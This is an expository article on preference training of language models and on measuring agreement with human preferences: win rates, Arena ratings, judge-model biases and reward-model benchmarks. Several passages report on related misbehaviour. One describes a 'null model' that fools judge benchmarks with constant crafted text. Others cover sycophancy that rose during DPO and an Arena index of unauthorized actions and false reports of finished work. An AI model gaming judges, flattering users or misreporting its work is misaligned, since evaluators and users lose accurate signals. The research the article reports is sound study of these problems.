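# Measuring whether language models match human preferences, after training and during it

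## How models are trained on preferences, and when they can be measured

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Developers first train it on a very large amount of text, mostly from the web. At that stage it continues text rather than answering questions. Nathan Lambert gives an example in the RLHF Book (2026). Given the opening words of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base named George W. Bush and then continued with text about calendar data, John McCain and the governor of Florida. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through further training, called post-training, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped. Much of post-training is based on preferences. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and training makes answers like the one they picked more likely.

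Developers usually check whether training worked by scoring the finished model's answers. They can also take measurements during training. Many of the measures they use are quantities that the training procedure computes, so their meaning depends on how that procedure works.

### Supervised fine-tuning and preference pairs

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, a model with parameters $\theta$ (its adjustable numbers) gives the whole answer the probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, which is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. SFT adjusts $\theta$ to minimize $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ on the examples. According to the RLHF Book, InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that set the standard recipe in 2022, needed about 10,000 examples, and Tülu 3 used about a million,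 most of them synthetic. Preference training starts from the SFT model, and developers keep a frozen copy, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, to measure how much the model changes.

The developer next collects preference pairs. Each pair consists of two answers to the same prompt, both from the SFT model in the classic recipe, and a rater labels one chosen ($y_c$) and the other rejected ($y_r$). Raters can also rank a longer list. InstructGPT's raters ranked four to nine answers per prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. When several raters judge the same pair, the majority decides. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that the vast majority of datasets either used a single rater or released only the majority verdict. When only the majority verdict is released, a pair that split the raters 51 to 49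 looks the same as a unanimous one.

Human labels are expensive, and much of today's preference data contains none. In some datasets a strong language model picks the better answer, and in others no person or model compares the answers. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes 125,000 of the pairs used to train OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Qwen3-32B wrote every chosen answer, and Qwen3-0.6B, a model about fifty times smaller, wrote every rejected one. A model that fits these pairs well has matched the rule of thumb that larger models write better answers, but the pairs can't show whether it also matches human preferences.

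### Reward models and reinforcement learning

The older way of using the pairs is to train a reward model, which gives any answer a single score $r(x, y)$. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)} + e^{r(x,y_r)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

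The left-hand side is the probability that a rater prefers the chosen answer to the rejected one. It is 50% when the reward model gives both answers the same score, 73% when the chosen answer scores 1 higher, and 95% when it scores 3 higher. Developers usually build the reward model by adding a small layer to the SFT model, and then train it to minimize $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$. The loss for a pair is 0.31 if the chosen answer scores 1 higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores 1 lower.

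The formula uses only the difference between two answers' scores, so adding a constant to every score changes nothing. The constant can even vary from prompt to prompt, because the two answers in a pair always share a prompt. A reward of 4.2 can therefore be interpreted only by comparing it with the reward for another answer to the same prompt. The formula also rests on the assumption that each answer has one underlying strength, which raters' choices measure with noise. As a result, the gap between two answers is zero both when raters are evenly split between firm preferences and when they have no preference.

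With a reward model in hand, developers run reinforcement learning. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and updates make high-scoring answers more likely. The usual objective is

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

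The first term is the average reward, over prompts $x$ from a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ and answers $y$ that the model writes. The second is a penalty for diverging from the reference model. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the KL divergence, is the average over those same answers of $\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$, and the constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\beta$ at 0.1, an answer that has become twenty times as likely as it was under the reference model loses 0.3 points of reward. Developers include the penalty because the reward model only approximates what people prefer, and a model that moves far from the reference model it started from can score higher while its answers get worse, which is called over-optimization.

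Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, works through the objective in a loop:

1. The model writes answers to a batch of prompts.
2. The reward model scores each answer, and the KL penalty comes off the score.
3. A further network, the value model, estimates at each token how much reward to expect. The difference between the reward obtained and the reward expected is the token's advantage.
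4. The update raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others. Once a token's probability has moved by a set fraction in the intended direction, for example 20%, the objective goes flat and the update leaves that token alone.

The value model is usually another large language model, so PPO uses a lot of memory. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has no value model. The model being trained writes several answers to one prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four answers earn 3, 3, 1 and 1, the average is 2, the standard deviation is 1, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. GRPO is now the common choice for training models to reason, and the RLHF Book notes that many of these training runs omit the KL penalty.

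### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which appeared in 2023, reaches for the same objective without a separate reward model and without reinforcement learning. The derivation, which Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, extend to a whole family of methods, starts from the fact that the KL-penalized objective has an exact solution:

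$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best possible model, $\pi^*$, takes the reference model's probabilities and tilts them towards high reward. $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities for prompt $x$ add up to one. Nobody can compute it in practice, since it is a sum over every possible answer. Let $\rho^*(x,y)$ stand for $\pi^*(y \mid x)$ divided by $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, the factor by which the best model raises or lowers an answer's probability. Solving for the reward then gives

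$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \rho^*(x,y) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

and here the Bradley-Terry model's indifference to constants pays off. Both answers in a pair share a prompt, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of $\pi^*$ turns the factor $\rho^*$ into $\rho_\theta$ and leaves a loss that needs only probabilities:

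$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho_\theta(x,y_c) - \beta \log \rho_\theta(x,y_r)\big)\big]$$

In this formula $\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}$ is the average over $\mathcal{D}$, the set of preference pairs. Each of the two terms inside the sigmoid $\sigma$ is an implicit reward, and their difference is the reward margin. Before the first update the trained model and the reference model are identical, so every margin is 0 and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Suppose that training then makes the chosen answer $e^4$ (about 55) times as likely as under the reference model, and the rejected answer $e^6$ (about 400) times less likely. With $\beta$ at 0.1 the margin is $0.1 \times (4 + 6) = 1$, which is again a 73% chance that the chosen answer is preferred. Over an answer of 200 tokens, a factor of 55 is a rise of only about 2% per token. Pairs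 in which the rejected answer has the higher implicit reward have the most weight in each update.

The RLHF Book concludes from several comparisons that DPO gives slightly worse results than reinforcement learning, but is widely used because it is simple. Many recipes now include both. OLMo 3 went through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), developers often skip preference training entirely for models meant mainly for reasoning or for work as agents. The stages also don't always run once and in order. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes production systems in which teams keep revising the preference data, the reward models and the evaluation prompts. In such systems, the next round of training often starts from the model produced by the previous one.

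### On-policy and off-policy

Reinforcement-learning researchers call the model in training the policy. A measure is on-policy if it uses answers the model itself has written, and off-policy if it uses stored answers, whatever their origin. Chen and colleagues sort two common measures this way. Win rate, the share of prompts on which a model's answer beats a fixed opponent's, is on-policy because the model has to write new answers for the comparison. Ranking accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which the model gives the chosen answer the higher probability, is off-policy because the model only has to assign probabilities to existing answers. An on-policy measure of quality takes much more work than an off-policy one, because the model has to generate text token by token and a person or another model then has to judge it, while an off-policy measure takes a single pass over stored text.

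Training can also be on-policy or off-policy. PPO and GRPO learn on-policy, from fresh answers. Ordinary DPO learns off-policy, from a fixed set of pairs, and the loss and margins it reports during training involve no new answers from the model. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes a middle course: before DPO begins or resumes, the developer has the current model write a batch of answers, turns them into pairs and mixes these with older data. This avoids the need to consult a judge throughout the run. Fresh answers are not always better, though. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) trained three models for two rounds each, with stored and fresh answers in every order. Llama-3 gained more from its own answers throughout, Phi-2 gained more from stored ones, and Zephyr gained more from its own answers only after a round on stored ones.

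### When a measure is taken and what it looks at

Training changes a model's parameters in thousands of small steps. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved at one of those steps, and developers can measure anything on a checkpoint that they can measure on the final model. Researchers often call an evaluation "post-hoc" when it scores the answers of a model whose training is over. That term combines two separate choices, when to measure and what to measure. Developers can measure during training or after it, and at either time they can examine the answers the model writes, the probabilities it assigns, or its internals, meaning its parameters and activations (the intermediate values it computes on the way to an output).

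| Object | Finished model | During training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | Win rate of the final model against a fixed opponent | Win rates that Rafailov and colleagues computed at four intermediate checkpoints |
| Probabilities | Ranking accuracy that Chen and colleagues computed for released chat models | KL divergence from the reference model, which Rafailov and colleagues tracked through one pass over the data |
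| Internals | Which parameters differ from those of the SFT model | Activations on a fixed set of prompts, compared with the reference model's at each checkpoint |

The same row can include both on-policy and off-policy measures. KL divergence and ranking accuracy both use probabilities, but KL divergence averages over the model's own answers (on-policy), while ranking accuracy averages over stored ones (off-policy).

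Scoring answers at every checkpoint still measures only answers, but it can show when a behavior appeared during training. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* scored a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model after each stage of its post-training. It found that the model's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled in the DPO stage and persisted through the reinforcement learning that followed. Testing only the final model would have revealed the high rate but not when it arose. The timing narrowed down the cause without identifying it, so the researchers trained variants on different parts of the DPO data, again scoring only their answers and not examining the network's internals. The pairs that GPT-4.1 had judged produced less sycophancy than the pairs built from a large and a small model.

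Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) argue in *Value Drifts* that research on the values models express has mostly examined fully trained models, typically by comparing their answers with opinion polls and surveys. They say these comparisons offer little insight into why a model came to express a value or when in post-training it acquired it.

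## Win rates, arena ratings and judge models

The usual way to score a finished model's answers is by its win rate against a fixed opponent. A judge, either a person or another language model, compares the two models' answers to each of $n$ prompts. The win rate is the average result, and most evaluators count a tie as half a win:

$$\hat{W} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i, \qquad s_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the model wins} \\ \tfrac{1}{2} & \text{if the judge calls a tie} \\ 0 & \text{if the opponent wins} \end{cases}$$

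Suppose 500 prompts produce 250 wins, 60 ties and 190 losses. The win rate, with each tie counted as half a win, is (250 + 30)/500, or 56%. Dropping the ties gives 250/440, or 56.8%, and counting only outright wins gives 250/500, or 50%. A published win rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the evaluator counted ties.

The standard error is the standard deviation of the 500 results (0.465 here) divided by $\sqrt{500}$, or 2.1 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 52% to 60%, and halving its width would take four times as many prompts. The interval accounts only for the uncertainty from sampling prompts. If the judge is biased toward long answers, that bias will affect new prompts too, so a larger sample won't remove it.

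### The argument that only win rate counts

*Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) proves that a form of win rate is the only evaluation "grounded" in preference data, where "grounded" means that it meets two conditions.

Preference-consistency is a condition on how a measure scores the simplest case, in which there is one prompt $x$, the model always answers $y$ and its opponent always answers $y_0$. The model's score must then be $h(P(y \succ y_0 \mid x))$, where $P(y \succ y_0 \mid x)$ is the probability that a rater prefers $y$ to $y_0$, and $h$ is a strictly increasing function. A measure that fails this condition can give a high score to a model that always writes the answer people like less.

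Prevalence-consistency requires that if a model behaves like model 1 on 30% of occasions and like model 2 on the rest, its score is 30% of model 1's score plus 70% of model 2's. The same must hold for mixtures of prompts and of opponents. Each comparison then counts in proportion to how often it would come up.

The result follows quickly from there. Any model is a mixture of models that each give one fixed answer, and the same is true of the opponent and of the set of prompts. Prevalence-consistency therefore breaks the score into a weighted sum over single comparisons, and preference-consistency fixes the value of each one:

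$$\phi = \mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\;\mathbb{E}_{y_0 \sim \pi_0(\cdot \mid x)}\big[h\big(P(y \succ y_0 \mid x)\big)\big]$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the opponent, and setting $h(p) = p$ gives the ordinary win rate. Ranking accuracy fails prevalence-consistency because it gives a stored pair full weight even if the model would almost never write either answer. A model could make every chosen answer a million times as likely as the rejected one and still put nearly all its probability on other answers that people dislike.

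The proof doesn't specify $h$, and the choice of $h$ can change which model ranks higher. Suppose model A beats the opponent 60% of the time on every prompt, while model B beats it 95% of the time on half the prompts and 20% of the time on the other half. The ordinary win rate favors A, by 60% to 57.5%. Using $h(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$ instead favors B, with an average of 0.78 to A's 0.41. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, this logarithmic version equals the average reward of the model's answers minus the average reward of the opponent's. We can't determine from preference data which of the two versions is right.

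Much of the result also depends on the second condition, which amounts to requiring that the score be an average. A developer might care most about the language in which a model does worst, or about getting varied answers when a user asks the same thing five times. Scores for those goals are not averages over single comparisons, so the definition excludes them. The proof is therefore a good reason to use a win rate only for someone who already wants an average.

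The largest gap in the argument is that it offers no help with choosing the formula's other inputs: the prompts, the competing model and the judge. Zhang and Ranganath describe the prompts and competing models as specified by the user, and the preference probabilities depend on who does the judging. If raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, then A has a high win rate against B and a low one against C, and both win rates are equally grounded. In their own experiments the judge was correct by construction, because they trained a judge model for each dataset, relabeled the preference pairs with it, and used it again to compute the win rates. Outside such a setup, the argument supports win rate over ranking accuracy or the DPO loss, including for choosing a checkpoint, once someone has settled on prompts, an opponent and a judge.

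### From votes to arena ratings

One way to address the problem of the opponent is to compare each model with many others. Arena, a public website that began in 2023 as a UC Berkeley research project called Chatbot Arena, does this with human judges. A visitor writes a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models, and then picks the left answer, picks the right one, calls a tie or marks both as bad. The site then reveals the models' names. Only votes cast before the names appear count, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

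Averaging each model's results would reward a model for meeting weak opponents. Arena instead fits the Bradley-Terry model to all the votes at once. The formula is the one used for reward models, with a single strength $\beta$ for each language model in place of a reward for each answer:

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \sigma(\beta_A - \beta_B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

A logistic regression finds the model strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. The published rating $R$ is a model's strength on a scale borrowed from chess, where a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time.

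Leads at the top are much smaller than that. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reproduced the ranking for the week ending September 6, 2026. Claude Fable 5 was first with 1507 ± 5 points from 27,189 votes, and Claude Opus 4.6 was second with 1505 ± 4 from 72,099. With a 2-point lead, Fable 5 is expected to win 50.3% of its comparisons with Opus 4.6. The top ten all had at least 1492 points, so the tenth model should win about 48% of its comparisons with the first.

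Arena now publishes a "rank spread" beside each rank to show such ties. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose entire interval is above its own. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose interval extends above the lower end of its own. Fable 5's interval ran from 1502 to 1512 and Opus 4.6's from 1501 to 1509, so either could have been first.

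Rating each model with a single number is a strong simplification. If people prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 70% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model always predicts that they will prefer A to C 77.8% of the time, even if the actual rate is different. The estimates also need a fair sample of comparisons, and enough of them to link every model to every other, directly or through other models.

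Ratings also measure models only relative to each other. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed in that time. On average, 17.1% of the votes were "both are bad", but for the same pair that share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In the fourteen pairs that met often in both years, it went from 15.5% to 23.3%. The rise hardly affected the ranking, and in 2024 the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend. The rise also appeared within individual voters, whom the researchers followed by network address, so a change in who was voting can't explain all of it. They had no access to the text of the prompts, but the result held when they controlled for language, topic and difficulty. A rating that isn't affected by rising standards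 is convenient for ranking models, but a developer can't use it to learn whether people find either answer good enough.

### Judge models and their benchmarks

Human votes take days to collect. From 2023, developers increasingly replaced the voters with a strong language model and the visitors' prompts with a fixed list. Three benchmarks of this kind dominated research papers:

| Benchmark | How the judge model scores answers |
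|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | Compares each answer with a baseline model's answer to the same instruction, giving a win rate |
| MT-Bench | Grades each answer from 1 to 10 in conversations of two turns |
| Arena-Hard-Auto | Compares answers to 500 difficult prompts taken from Arena with a baseline's |

AlpacaEval was fast and cheap, and its makers had checked it against 20,000 human annotations. Its best-known flaw was that a model could raise its win rate by writing more. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced a correction, which became standard in AlpacaEval 2.0. For each model, a logistic regression predicts the judge's choice from three things:

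$$P(\text{model wins on } x) = \sigma\Big(\theta + \phi \tanh\!\big(\tfrac{\Delta\ell}{s}\big) + \psi\,\gamma_x\Big)$$

In this formula, $\theta$ is the model's strength relative to the baseline, $\Delta\ell$ is the difference in length between the two answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference, and $\psi\gamma_x$ accounts for the difficulty of instruction $x$. The length-controlled win rate is the average prediction with the length term set to zero. If a model is exactly as strong as the baseline but its long answers add 0.4 inside the sigmoid, its raw win rate is 60% and its length-controlled win rate is 50%. *RainbowPO* (2024) reports that the correction raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval's leaderboard and Arena's from 0.93 to 0.98.

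A better match between leaderboards does not guarantee a better match with people on any given comparison. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) had both people and a GPT-4 judge compare three versions of GPT-4's answers with AlpacaEval's baseline:

| Version of the answers | Win rate, people | Win rate, judge | Length-controlled win rate, judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
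| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
| Written for higher quality | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

The uncorrected figure was closer to the human one every time, and for concise answers the corrected figure was 24 points off. People judged the answers as they stood, while the correction estimates what the judge would have chosen had the lengths been equal. When an answer is longer because it contains more of what the reader wanted, removing the effect of length also removes some of the effect of quality. The paper instead compares each answer with a baseline answer of similar length. The judge's and people's win rates then differed by little more than a point on all three versions.

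People also like length and formatting. *Does style matter?* (2024), from LMSYS, the research organization that then ran Chatbot Arena, added style terms to the regression behind the ratings. Each term is the difference between the two answers' values for a feature, divided by the sum of those values. Twenty extra tokens therefore matter much more when the other answer has 20 tokens (20/60) than when it has 500 (20/1020). Length had a coefficient of 0.249, about eight times that of the strongest formatting feature, the number of lists. With style controlled, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th place and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

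LMSYS acknowledged that this analysis was observational. Step-by-step reasoning, for example, makes an answer both longer and more likely to be right, and the regression can't separate the two effects. Arena later extended the controls to emoji and to how positive an answer sounds. It went back to the plain ratings for its search leaderboard in August 2025, because style seemed to work differently there.

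### Position, family resemblance and constant answers

Judge models also tend to favor an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. AlpacaEval randomizes the order by default, which keeps the bias from favoring either model but still makes win rates less precise. If a judge picks the first answer regardless of quality in 30% of comparisons, a model that deserves to win 70% of the time will win only 64% (0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 50%). Judging each pair in both orders shows how often this happens, but doubles the number of judgments.

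Judges also favor models trained on data from the judge itself or a related model. This bias matters more for preference training, because developers often use the same model to produce training data and to judge the result. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o rated the training answers for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and supplied model answers of its own. GPT-4o was also the judge and the opponent in the evaluation, where the Llama model's length-controlled win rate rose from 31.7% to 45.3%. The paper cites an estimate that the bias is about 24% on average when the judge and the data source are the same model, and 3 to 9% when they belong to the same family.

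When a larger Llama model replaced GPT-4o as the annotator, the 8-billion-parameter model kept 62% of its improvement, so that portion can't come from training on GPT-4o's ratings. The remaining 38% might reflect favoritism, or GPT-4o might be the better annotator, and these runs can't distinguish the two. When the opponent was instead an older version of GPT-4, the Llama-annotated run kept only 45% of the improvement, while a Mistral model in the same study went from keeping 82% to matching the GPT-4o-annotated run. The same trained models therefore support different conclusions about the value of a proprietary annotator depending on the opponent, which Zhang and Ranganath's proof leaves the evaluator to choose.

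A model can score highly on automatic benchmarks without responding to the prompt. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) built a "null model" that returns the same text for every instruction, crafted to mislead the judge. It achieved a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench, all scores at the top of the leaderboard. The answer is part of the judge model's prompt, so it can influence the judging, and controlling for length does not prevent this.

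No developer would release such a model, but the result limits what a high correlation with human rankings can establish. That correlation is measured on models whose developers wanted them to write good answers. It may be weak evidence that the benchmark can correctly rank a model that training has pushed towards whatever the judge rewards, which is the case an evaluator of preference training most needs to catch.

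Newer judges agree well with people on rankings. *Decentralized Arena* (2026) pools pairwise judgments from many models, so that no single judge's bias decides the outcome, and reports a correlation of up to 97% with human judgments across 66 models. Arena has gone back to using a reward model, which it trained on millions of its own votes and found to be 8 to 10% more accurate at predicting people's choices than general-purpose judges such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The reward model's predictions replace people's votes, and the ordinary regression turns them into a rating in under an hour.

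To test this system, called AutoEval, Arena trained the reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and applied it to models released later. The rank correlation between AutoEval's ratings and those from human votes was above 0.98. AutoEval picked the better model in over 90% of pairs more than 10 points apart, and in every pair more than 15 points apart. That makes it useful for sorting a long list of candidates, but less so at the top, where fewer than 16 points separated the first ten models in September. Rankings are also easier to match than individual votes, because a judge can get many votes wrong and still order the models correctly, as long as its errors don't favor particular models.

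### Preference leaderboards in late 2026

AlpacaEval 2.0 still appears in papers published in 2026, though the experiments in Tsai and colleagues' paper date from 2024. Arena is the public comparison that developers watch for new models. In June 2026 it reported more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that the company has annualized revenue of $100 million from selling detailed performance analyses to companies, including the laboratories whose models it ranks.

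Under the rules in force in October 2026, published in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the leaderboard includes only models that the public can use. A model needs at least 1,000 votes and usually gets many more. Every battle includes at least one public model, and at least 20% of battles are between two public models. Arena may show some models more often than others, and the regression reweights the votes to compensate.

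Arena keeps changing its method and records the changes in its *Leaderboard Changelog*. Filters remove repeated prompts (about 10% of votes), prompts that try to make a model reveal its name (under 4%) and, since September 2025, votes from people whose voting pattern looks arbitrary. Since March 2026, the site has turned 10% of ordinary one-model chats into battles partway through. Votes from these battles began to count in May, and they come with longer and harder prompts and more coding.

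They also introduced two new biases. Voters favored the answer on the left, and models from the same company as the one they had been chatting with. Arena added a term for each bias to the regression, much as LMSYS had done for length. Such a term removes a bias's average effect, but only if someone has noticed the bias and can measure it.

Other leaderboards on the site have moved away from votes. Agent Arena, which opened in June 2026, ranks models on long tasks by users' behavior, such as whether they download the resulting file, express disapproval or ask for another attempt. According to Arena's *Product Changelog*, a ranking by factual accuracy followed in July, and in October an index of unauthorized actions, false attribution and false reports of finished work. The behavioral signals have needed correction too. The "steerability" score at first measured only whether a model fixed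 a mistake after the user pointed it out, so a model that made no mistakes got no credit. Arena changed the definition on September 30, 2026. Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, has run a competing preference leaderboard since 2025. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes the leaderboard's controls for style and the makeup of its users.

### Private testing and selective submission

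A public leaderboard gives developers a reason to tune their models to rank well on it. In April 2025, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) began the dispute over how far they had done so. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. The paper found that Arena let companies test unreleased variants under code names and publish only the one they chose. It counted 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google between January and March 2025, shortly before Meta released Llama 4.

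Picking the best of several noisy scores inflates the result even when all the variants are equally good. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling Arena. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena, which operated the site at the time, pointed out in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two confidence intervals overlapped and that the difference was therefore ordinary noise.

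That is correct, and it also causes the inflation. The confidence intervals were about ±21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11. With that much noise, the highest-scoring of 27 identical variants would on average score about 22 points above its true rating.

The two sides differ more on the size of the effect in practice. Singh and colleagues' simulations gave a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena objected that such figures depend entirely on the spread between variants that the simulation assumes, and the mismatch between the two figures supports this. LMArena's own estimate was about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes come in after release. Since September 2025 Arena has marked the score of any privately tested model as "preliminary" until it has collected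 enough new votes, which deals with the noise as long as readers wait until the label is removed.

New votes don't remove the advantage of choosing among variants that really differ. Singh and colleagues also entered two versions of a larger Cohere model, both finalists in the company's internal tests, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. LMArena regards such selection as a benefit, since a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. Whether it is a benefit depends on how closely Arena voters' preferences match quality in general.

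Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick in Arena that differed from the model it released. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes Arena's statement that Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena published more than 2,000 of the battles and added the released version. It now requires a company that wants a score for a model before its public release to confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical, and it removes the model if they differ.

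Private testing also gives developers data from Arena. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all Arena prompts, while 83 open-weight models together had received 30%. They also fine-tuned models on equal amounts of data, varying the share that came from Arena. Raising that share from none to 70% lifted the win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little gain on other tasks. LMArena replied that the result doesn't carry over to its own ratings, because Arena-Hard is a fixed set of 500 prompts scored by a judge model, without human votes. The experiment doesn't settle whether it does, but it shows that a developer can double a win rate by training on prompts like those in the test, without a matching improvement elsewhere.

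Arena has since adopted some of the critics' proposals, including a public list of retired models. It did not accept proposals to cap private variants and publish every score. The October 2026 rules still let companies test several variants before release, subject to the site's capacity, and withdraw them. Arena also still gives those companies conversation data from the tests to help them improve their models.

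## Whether a model ranks answers as people do

Preference pairs allow a cheaper check than a win rate. The evaluator only has to count how often a model puts the chosen answer ahead of the rejected one. Researchers call the result accuracy, but they use that word for three different measures:

| Measure | A pair counts as right when | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-model accuracy | $r(x,y_c) > r(x,y_r)$ | A separate model that scores answers |
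| Implicit-reward accuracy | $\beta\log\rho_\theta(x,y_c) > \beta\log\rho_\theta(x,y_r)$ | How DPO has changed the language model's probabilities |
| Ranking accuracy | $\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) > \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)$ | The language model's probabilities themselves |

The implicit reward and the model's own probabilities can rank the same pair of answers differently. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −60 and the rejected answer −50, and DPO moves them to −58 and −53. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the implicit rewards are 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 and 0.1 × (−3) = −0.3. The margin is 0.5, and the loss on the pair has fallen from 0.69 to 0.47. The implicit reward now ranks the chosen answer higher, but the model is still about 150 times as likely to produce the rejected answer, down from about 22,000 times.

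The implicit reward can also be wrong when the ranking is right. If the log-probabilities start at −50 for the chosen answer and −60 for the rejected one, and training moves them to −53 and −58, the implicit reward favors the rejected answer because its log-probability rose while the chosen answer's fell. The chosen answer is still more probable, so the ranking is correct. Implicit-reward accuracy depends on how training changed the probabilities, whereas ranking accuracy depends only on their final values. Chen and colleagues consider ranking accuracy more important in practice, because a model writes by sampling from its own probabilities.

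Length complicates ranking accuracy. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so longer answers tend to have lower probabilities whatever their quality, and chosen answers are usually longer. Many researchers therefore also compare answers after dividing each log-probability by the number of tokens. If the chosen answer in the first example has 60 tokens and the rejected one has 40, the reference model's average log-probabilities per token are −1 and −1.25, so the length-normalized ranking was right before training began. However, it isn't clear how to sample text from length-normalized probabilities, so the normalized accuracy may describe a model that nobody can run.

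### Benchmarks for reward models

*RewardBench* (2024) was the first widely used benchmark for reward models. It tests them on preference pairs that cover chat, reasoning and safety. Its leaderboard included ordinary reward models and the implicit rewards of DPO models.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version of RewardBench with 1,865 prompts. Most items have one correct answer and three incorrect ones, and the reward model must give the correct answer the highest score. Random guessing scores 25% on these items, compared with 50% on the original benchmark. Leading models scored at least 20 points lower than on the original. Some of that drop comes from the format, because a reward model that wins each comparison 90% of the time would win all three only 73% of the time if its errors were independent. The best reward model in the study, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B,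 averaged 84.1%. It scored 98.4% at spotting off-topic answers, but only 66.3% at checking precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u".

One of the six domains, called Ties, has prompts with several correct answers, such as a request for a color of the rainbow. A reward model should score every correct color above every wrong answer, by more than the gap between its highest and lowest scores for correct colors. Otherwise reinforcement learning would push the language model towards always naming the same color. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) still uses the benchmark but leaves out this domain because its judges have to pick a single best answer.

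RewardBench 2 mostly doesn't measure agreement with people. About 70% of its prompts come from real users, but the labels depend on correctness. A program checks whether answers follow precise instructions, and two language models must agree that an answer is factually accurate. Malik and colleagues chose this design because pairwise preferences are subjective.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark that covers both. One part contains 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, cast by 6,120 people on answers from 20 models. The other has 2,555 prompts with checkable solutions and 32 sampled answers to each. On the human votes, the best reward model agreed with the voter 66.6% of the time, and the best panel of judge models did so 68.6% of the time. These figures are hard to compare with a perfect score of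 100%, because only one person voted on each pair and another might have voted differently.

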